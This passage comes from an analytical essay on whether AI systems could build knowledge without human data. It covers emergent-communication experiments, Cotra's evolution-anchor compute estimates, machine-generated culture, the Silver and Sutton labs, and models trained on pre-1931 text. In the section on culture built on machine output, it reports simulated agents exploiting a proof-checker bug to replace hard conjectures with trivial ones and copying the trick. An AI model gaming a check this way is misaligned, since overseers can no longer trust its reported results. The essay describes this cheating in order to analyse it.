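The experiment tested whether the agents' code would be *compositional*, meaning that each part of a message has its own meaning, as "red" and "square" do in "red square". When each agent had 64 symbols, it wasn't. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. This worked almost perfectly in training, but the agents had no code for objects they had never discussed, so they succeeded on new objects only 25.6 per cent of the time, where random guessing would give about 6 per cent.

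The team then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per property and one per value. The agents still did not use the symbols that way. Once the answerer knew which two properties to describe, it had only 16 cases to distinguish, and two symbols out of twelve give 144 combinations. It assigned combinations to cases in a way that gave the individual symbols no stable meaning.

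A compositional code appeared only after the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Two answers, each chosen from four symbols, give exactly 16 combinations. Without memory, the answerer couldn't tell which round it was in, so it couldn't give a symbol different meanings in different rounds. One question now always asked for colour, and one particular answer to it always meant blue. The agents could describe many new objects this way, though they still made some mistakes.

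The researchers gave the agents colour, style and shape as separate inputs, so the agents didn't have to discover these categories themselves. Even so, succeeding at the task didn't lead them to use one word for each concept. They started doing that when they had too little memory and too few symbols to do anything else.

Other researchers have studied how having to teach newcomers affects a language. Li and Bowling (2019) regularly replaced old agents with new ones and found that this affected how structured the agents' language became. Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) found that agents could often describe new combinations without a compositional code if they had practised on enough different ones. But compositional codes were easier for new agents to learn, even those with a different design. Once such a code exists, it may therefore spread through a population that regularly has to teach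 it to new agents.

All of these pressures apply to people because we have small memories, talk slowly and die. They might not apply to machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little of what they think. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data may not need such abstractions, or may form very different ones. The answerer with 64 symbols is a small example of this. A machine culture could presumably work without anything like human words, but people would find it very hard to understand.

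### The price of starting over

Medicine is far more complex than a sequence of digits, and our own history is the only precedent for how much computation it takes to get from random behaviour to human ability. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used that history in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. As Epoch AI explains, her method treats computing power as the main bottleneck and compares the computation AI would need with several biological quantities. The largest is the *evolution anchor*, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe in a 2023 review as an estimate of the computation done by all animals over the course of evolution.

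Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied about 10²⁵ operations per second, for the nervous systems of all animals alive at one time, by about 10¹⁶ seconds. The largest AI training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so repeating evolution would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much computation.

Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ in about 24 years. But much of the growth comes from spending, which has risen about 2.5 times a year, and 24 years of that would multiply the bill by roughly three billion. If spending stayed level and hardware kept improving by 1.5 times a year, reaching 10⁴¹ would take about 80 years. Better algorithms could shorten this, and Cotra expected them to lower the requirement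 to about 10³⁶ by 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review found that she had underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow. The blog Cold Takes concluded from her figures that even the evolution anchor will probably become affordable this century.

The estimate may be far too high, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Most of those operations took place in very simple animals as they found food and avoided being eaten. Useful mutations also took time to appear, and most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. An engineer, by contrast, can reward the ability she wants and copy a trained network. According to *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky thinks the right comparison lies somewhere between evolution, which finds improvements by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which a well-designed mind learns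 as much as it can from its experience.

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations may also be too low. It counts the animals' nervous systems but not their surroundings, and agents need an environment to evolve in. If simulating that environment took a thousand operations for every one in an animal's nervous system, the total would be about 10⁴⁴. A simulation that used much less computation might leave out whatever made intelligence useful. We also know of only one planet where evolution produced people. If evolution on most similar planets never gets that far, 10⁴¹ covers only one successful attempt, and the expected total would be higher.

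The anchor also includes more computation than the question of human culture requires. A system that learns from scratch may still have a learning algorithm designed by people, so it would have to repeat only what people did with their brains, not the evolution of the brain itself. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, thirty years of life take about 10²⁴ operations, and the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived used about 10³⁵ in total.

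| What the machines would repeat | Operations | Compared with the largest published run |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of one human life | 10²⁴ | One five-hundredth |
| Every human life so far | 10³⁵ | 200 million times as much |
| The evolution of animals | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times as much |

The middle row is a very rough estimate. Most people spent little of their lives discovering anything new, so a well-organised population of machines might need much less computing. But people also ran their experiments in the real world, which required no computing. To rediscover nardoo, machines would need real plants or a simulation that already contains the biochemistry.

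The first row doesn't describe learning from scratch either, because a child receives an evolved brain and a culture. It does suggest why developers use human text, which lets a model skip most of the work described in the other two rows. This is a very strong case for the efficiency claim, but not for the necessity claim.

### Culture built on machine output

Machines could also start with human culture and add to it. Genewein and colleagues describe AI systems that improve through data they produce while working, such as software tools, proofs, simulators and notes, which later systems can look up or train on. They compare this to cultural evolution and include any data that saves someone effort later. AlphaZero already did something similar when it trained on its own games.

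They expect such a culture to change faster than ours, because programs can copy their memories and share experience in bulk. But they caution that an agent may not be able to learn to make good decisions just from a record of what another agent did, because the record can leave out what caused what.

There is also some evidence that models stop improving, or get worse, when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. This can happen because rare ideas get lost. Suppose an idea appears in one of every 1,000 texts that a model writes, and its successor trains on 1,000 of them. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none contains the idea, in which case the successor can't learn it from them. Genewein and colleagues think developers may avoid such decline by using extra computation to improve the outputs before reusing them, as AlphaZero's search improved on its network's first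 guess. This is easiest where a computer can check the result, as in formal mathematics.

However, a faulty check lets errors spread quickly. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly copied the trick and used it on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

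Such a culture might also be unable to escape human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because only something that experiences the world can connect symbols to it. For example, the group thinks that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text containing only science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

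They may be right about that model, but it can't run experiments, and people also needed more than old books to get from Newton to Einstein. AlphaZero developed its own chess concepts by playing, without human games and presumably without experiencing anything. This counts against the strong form of Lerchner's argument, at least for worlds as simple as a chessboard. Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that systems may have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them in the physical world. If so, AI could discover new physics or biology no faster than the experiments could be run.

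Human and machine culture are already hard to separate. DeepSeek's base model learned partly from web pages that contained other models' answers, and mathematicians are reading proofs that machines wrote. Each new model may therefore learn from people who learned from an earlier model. Even if machines later developed their own language, that would not prove they could have started without people, because they would have got their first concepts and problems from human text. Cook's generations of agents are better evidence, although their tasks were tiny, because the ones that started from random weights never learned from human text.

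How far a machine culture drifts from ours probably depends on who has to use its results. One program can pass a Lean proof to another without anyone reading it, and definitions that shorten later proofs could accumulate for years before a mathematician looked at them. But a company that sells medical advice has to put it in words that patients understand, so it has a reason to keep rewarding its models for using human concepts.

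## The laboratories that want to do without human data

Two new companies are betting that advanced AI will learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human culture. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on AlphaGo, has started Ineffable Intelligence in London, and Richard Sutton has started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The companies disagree about where an agent should get that experience. Ineffable plans to use simulated worlds, while Oak Lab's founders think no simulation can be rich enough.

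### The argument for experience

The shared argument begins with the supply of data. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They think models have learned nearly all they can from such data about mathematics, programming and science. If so, developers need another source, but they have no reason to discard the human data they already have.

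They next argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important fields, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what people have written. The premise behind this, that imitation cannot exceed its source, is too strong if taken literally. A model that picks the most common of many human answers can beat most of the people it learned from, and old texts may contain measurements that nobody has explained yet.

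The premise is more convincing when it concerns human judges. If an expert rates each action before anyone has seen its results, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it proved to be a key to AlphaGo's victory. Human judges might have trained the program not to play it. However, AlphaGo found the move even though it had started by imitating human games. The example therefore supports rewarding results instead of expert approval, but not discarding human examples.

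The last premise is that experience improves along with the learner, while training data from any fixed procedure eventually becomes too easy. Self-play is the clearest case. Two equal players each win about half their games however good they are, so each result carries about one bit of information. If a program passes a fixed test 99.9 per cent of the time, each result carries only about 0.011 bits, and the program learns almost nothing from further practice. Most real tasks have no opponent that improves with the learner. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent helping someone learn Spanish could use exam results as its reward, but the exam won't get harder as the agent becomes a better teacher.

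These premises make a good case for training on experience as well as human data, as developers of language models already do. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work and AlphaProof as early signs of the change, but both systems learned from human text first. Silver and Sutton also say that researchers turned to human data because earlier reinforcement-learning programs mastered games and other closed problems with exact rewards, but never the open-ended problems of the real world. In their account, human text gave models breadth, but the models lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They hope to combine that breadth with the ability to discover.

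### What agents would still take from people

They don't want to remove people from training either. In their view, an expert who approves a cake recipe in advance gives the agent a worse signal than a person who eats the cake and reports whether it tastes good. They call the eater's report *grounded* because it measures a consequence of what the agent did. Exam results, energy consumption and heart rate are grounded too. They add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people.

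People would also choose the goal. A user might ask for better fitness, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on measurements. In a simplified form, the reward might be

r = w₁ · sleep + w₂ · steps − w₃ · resting heart rate.

The agent changes its behaviour to increase r. A second process changes the weights, w₁ to w₃, to increase the user's reported satisfaction. If the agent earns its reward by sending the user on midnight walks, she complains, and the second process raises the weight on sleep. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to direct a large amount of learning. They also expect this feedback to correct many badly chosen rewards before serious harm occurs, though they don't claim that it always will.

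This works only if the user notices the harm in time. Burke and Wills would have reported that nardoo relieved their hunger, and an agent that learned from such reports would have kept serving it. A test for vitamin B1 would have revealed the problem, but someone has to know the vitamin matters before deciding to test for it. So a reward based on results still depends on people knowing which results to measure.

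### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's distrust of built-in human knowledge goes back much further. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation end up far ahead of methods that rely on what researchers know about a problem. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. With a fixed amount of computing, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and methods that can use the extra computing overtake the others.

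He gives several examples. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn what to look for replaced features that people had designed. Cyc, which Sutton doesn't mention, fits the pattern equally well.

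Language models are harder to classify. They fit the lesson because nobody programmed grammar or common sense into them, and they improved as developers trained them with more computing power. But nearly everything they learn at first comes from people, which seems to conflict with the lesson.

The essay supports both readings. In 2019 Sutton objected to researchers building their own understanding into programs, but evidently not to human data as such, since he credits modern speech recognition partly to "learning on huge training sets", which for speech means recordings of people. Yet he ends by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model contains a great deal of what we have discovered.

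Sutton gave his answer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with him and Javed. He called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They succeeded because they could use so much computing, but the internet is finite, and he thinks relying on it eventually holds them back. So far, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has let developers keep using more computing when text runs short. If that continues to work, language models will look more like a positive example than a negative one.

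### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company rejects human data more firmly than his paper with Sutton does. *The Superlearner*, an announcement by the company's investor Index Ventures, describes a system that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, without human data. If it succeeded, it would rediscover language, science and mathematics along the way. Sequoia Capital, another investor, describes a plan with no pretraining or imitation, in which an agent learns in a world designed to teach it. World models like DreamerV3's are central to the plan, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

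Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, also invested and offered access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud as its computing supplier, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted that it had "no product". Press reports up to September describe no technical results. Even Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* calls the timeline uncertain and the bet "genuinely contrarian".

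For now, the best evidence for the plan is the record of AlphaZero and its relatives, which is mixed. Three of Silver's six new cofounders worked with him on AlphaStar. When that team left human games out of a smaller experiment, the program played worse than StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent. Ineffable has to do better in worlds that are presumably much more complicated than StarCraft.

A world designed for teaching could help, since its builders could put easy tasks before hard ones and reward progress along the way. But they would then be supplying human knowledge, as DreamerV3's designers did with their list of 12 items. To design a world for an agent meant to rediscover science, the builders would need to know a lot about how people discovered it.

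Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, share Silver's dissatisfaction with language models but doubt that learning by action is enough. Learning by action usually takes a huge number of attempts and needs a precisely specified reward, which natural settings rarely provide. Games are an easy case because they offer few actions and their states are simple to track. But a robot may have 200 to 300 separate ways to move, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of ways to move.

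Their remedy is to add learning by observation. A system that learns to predict what it sees can develop a compact description of its surroundings, which makes trial and error much easier. They cite a program that learned such a description from the screen images of Atari games and then played as well as one that was given a hand-coded description. Infants seem to learn both ways. They watch the world long before they can do much in it, but they learn to walk mainly by trying. Observation doesn't require human language or human concepts, because a camera can record falling leaves as well as people. Ineffable could therefore adopt the remedy without giving up much of its aim, though people would still have to choose what to record.

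### Oak Lab and the big world

Oak Lab is based on what Sutton and Javed call the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton finds this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that if two systems are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations. An approximation that works well in one part of the world will be poor in another, so the agent has to keep learning wherever it goes.

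Language models mostly don't do this, since their weights normally stay fixed once people start using them. Simply updating the weights after each new example damages what the model already knew, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton thinks it can be solved in two steps. First, each weight gets its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. Second, the network keeps receiving new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety it started with.

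An algorithm called *continual backprop* carries out the second step. Sutton and his colleagues published it in *Nature* before the company existed. In the interview, he and Javed describe what they hope to achieve in the next couple of years but present no results from Oak Lab itself. Their long-term target is a system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

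Oak Lab is much less hostile to human data than Ineffable. Javed does not object to pretraining, only to stopping there, and he wants agents to encounter human culture as part of their experience. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones.

Sutton also said that no animal learns from examples of the right output. When the interviewer Sonya Huang objected that school works this way, he replied that school is a tiny part of what people learn. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. They are right about muscles, but a child who never learned anything from other people could not find out that the capital is Paris. Later her co-interviewer,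 Alfred Lin, said that school had given him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge far faster than experience could. Javed agreed, but he thinks a new way of looking at things has to come from the agent's own experience.

### Why a simulator may be too small

The big world hypothesis is also an objection to Ineffable's plan, since a simulator is far smaller than the world it imitates. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To simulate its flights, engineers would first have to work out what the echoes are like, whereas a real drone could learn from flying. When Huang pointed out that several companies had successfully trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation, Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they differed from real driving. He wants the agent to build and correct its own simulator from experience.

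Sutton said that no system in the field yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he acknowledged that there might be a counterexample. MuZero is one, but it learned its model in board games and Atari games, which are small worlds.

A simulator also can contain only facts that its builders know or that follow from its rules. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy that general relativity later explained. An agent in a simulator that follows Newton's laws would never see this discrepancy, however long it watched Mercury.

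But an agent can still discover consequences of the rules that the builders never noticed, as AlphaGo Zero did when it found new corner sequences in Go. Simulation therefore suits mathematics, programming and games, where the rules define the whole subject, much better than it suits physics or biology. A more detailed simulation would help only where the builders already know the relevant laws, and it would add to the computation required, which the evolution anchor suggests could be enormous.

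Defenders of simulation can answer that the agent only needs to learn how to learn in simulation, and could then find out the facts for itself in the real world. This is a reasonable hope, but no one has shown it at close to the necessary scale. The models that did best at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 had also learned from human text.

### Slow experiments and unclear instructions

Learning directly from the real world avoids the simulator's errors but takes much longer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials can't be completed overnight, and they suggest that such delays may limit how fast AI improves itself.

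Besides waiting for results, the agent has to tell which of its actions worked. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, an agent tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on carbon dioxide measurements. Suppose its best action lowers a yearly measurement by 1 unit, while the measurement varies by 20 units from year to year for unrelated reasons. Averaging over n years reduces that variation to 20/√n, so the agent would need 400 years of measurements to reduce it to the size of the effect. Running many agents at once wouldn't help, since they share one atmosphere and would all get the same reading. Climate scientists avoid the wait by using physics and chemistry that other people have worked out. The agent could do the same, but it would then be relying on human knowledge.

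Silver and Sutton's agents also have to understand requests such as "improve my fitness". A language model can, but an agent that had invented its own language would have to learn ours first. Learning it after forming its own concepts might protect the originality Silver wants, but it would also make misunderstandings more likely, because the agent would have to fit human words to concepts that people may not share. Silver and Sutton warn that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret, and that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

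Even an agent with excellent English might have options that human concepts don't cover. A patient who asks for a treatment without serious side effects is thinking of the kinds doctors have seen. If the agent can change the body in ways nobody has imagined, the request may not determine whether a particular change is acceptable. This could happen with any system far more capable than people, including one that started from human text. But a system that had learned how people use the phrase would be more likely to recognise that the case was unclear and ask.

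### A model trained among flat-earthers

Silver has argued that a language model trained in a society that believed the earth was flat would go on believing it. Similarly, he and Sutton suggest in their paper that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People had to test their ideas against the world to get beyond each of these explanations, and Silver and Sutton think a machine would have to do the same.

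Whether that is true depends on what the society wrote down. Suppose it recorded that at noon on midsummer's day the sun was directly overhead in one city and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another, 800 kilometres to the north. If the earth is round and the sun far away, these records give a circumference of 800 × 360/7.2, or 40,000 kilometres. But they fit a flat earth equally well if the sun is only 800/tan 7.2°, or about 6,300 kilometres, above it. A third record, from a city 4,000 kilometres north of the first, could decide between the two, because the sun there would be 36 degrees from overhead on the round earth and about 32 on the flat one.

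Training a model to predict enough records of this kind would push it towards the round-earth formula, even if every author in its training data called the earth flat. If asked directly, it might still answer that the earth was flat, because people in its texts would. Silver is therefore probably right about how the model would answer but may be wrong about what it could work out. His argument is strongest if nobody recorded the third angle, because somebody would then have to travel north and measure it.

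Researchers can study the question with language models trained only on text from before a certain date. Ranke-4B is a family of such models, each with 4 billion parameters and a different cutoff year, the earliest being 1913. Their output tends to reflect the attitudes of their time, which makes them interesting to historians and fits Silver's prediction.

Another model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1931. Its developers gave it a few short programs in Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years later, and it wrote some very simple ones. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, it produced the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. So a model can make some use of an idea absent from its training text, at least when given examples.

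These tests mean little if later text has leaked into the training data. Both groups trained their models from scratch, since a modern model told to ignore everything after 1913 would still have learned from it. They also selected documents by date, but an archive may list the wrong year, and an old book may have a modern introduction. The developers of talkie-1930 tried to filter out documents with anachronistic wording, yet an early version still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Questioners can also give the answer away, for example by asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space, which is the hardest part of Einstein's idea.

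Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of this kind. Developers would train a model on what people knew shortly before 1915 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did. Nothing Ranke-4B or talkie-1930 is known to have done comes close. But both models are small, and Ranke-4B learned from about 80 billion tokens of text, compared with 185 times as many for DeepSeek's base model.

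The test may also be more feasible for a model trained on text than it sounds, because Einstein did not need to run an experiment of his own. Astronomers had published the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before 1915, and mathematicians had published the geometry of curved spaces. If a model passed without any later physics leaking into its training data, the result would refute the idea that a system trained on text is limited to what the writers believed. A failure would be harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist who had access to the same papers also failed to find the theory.
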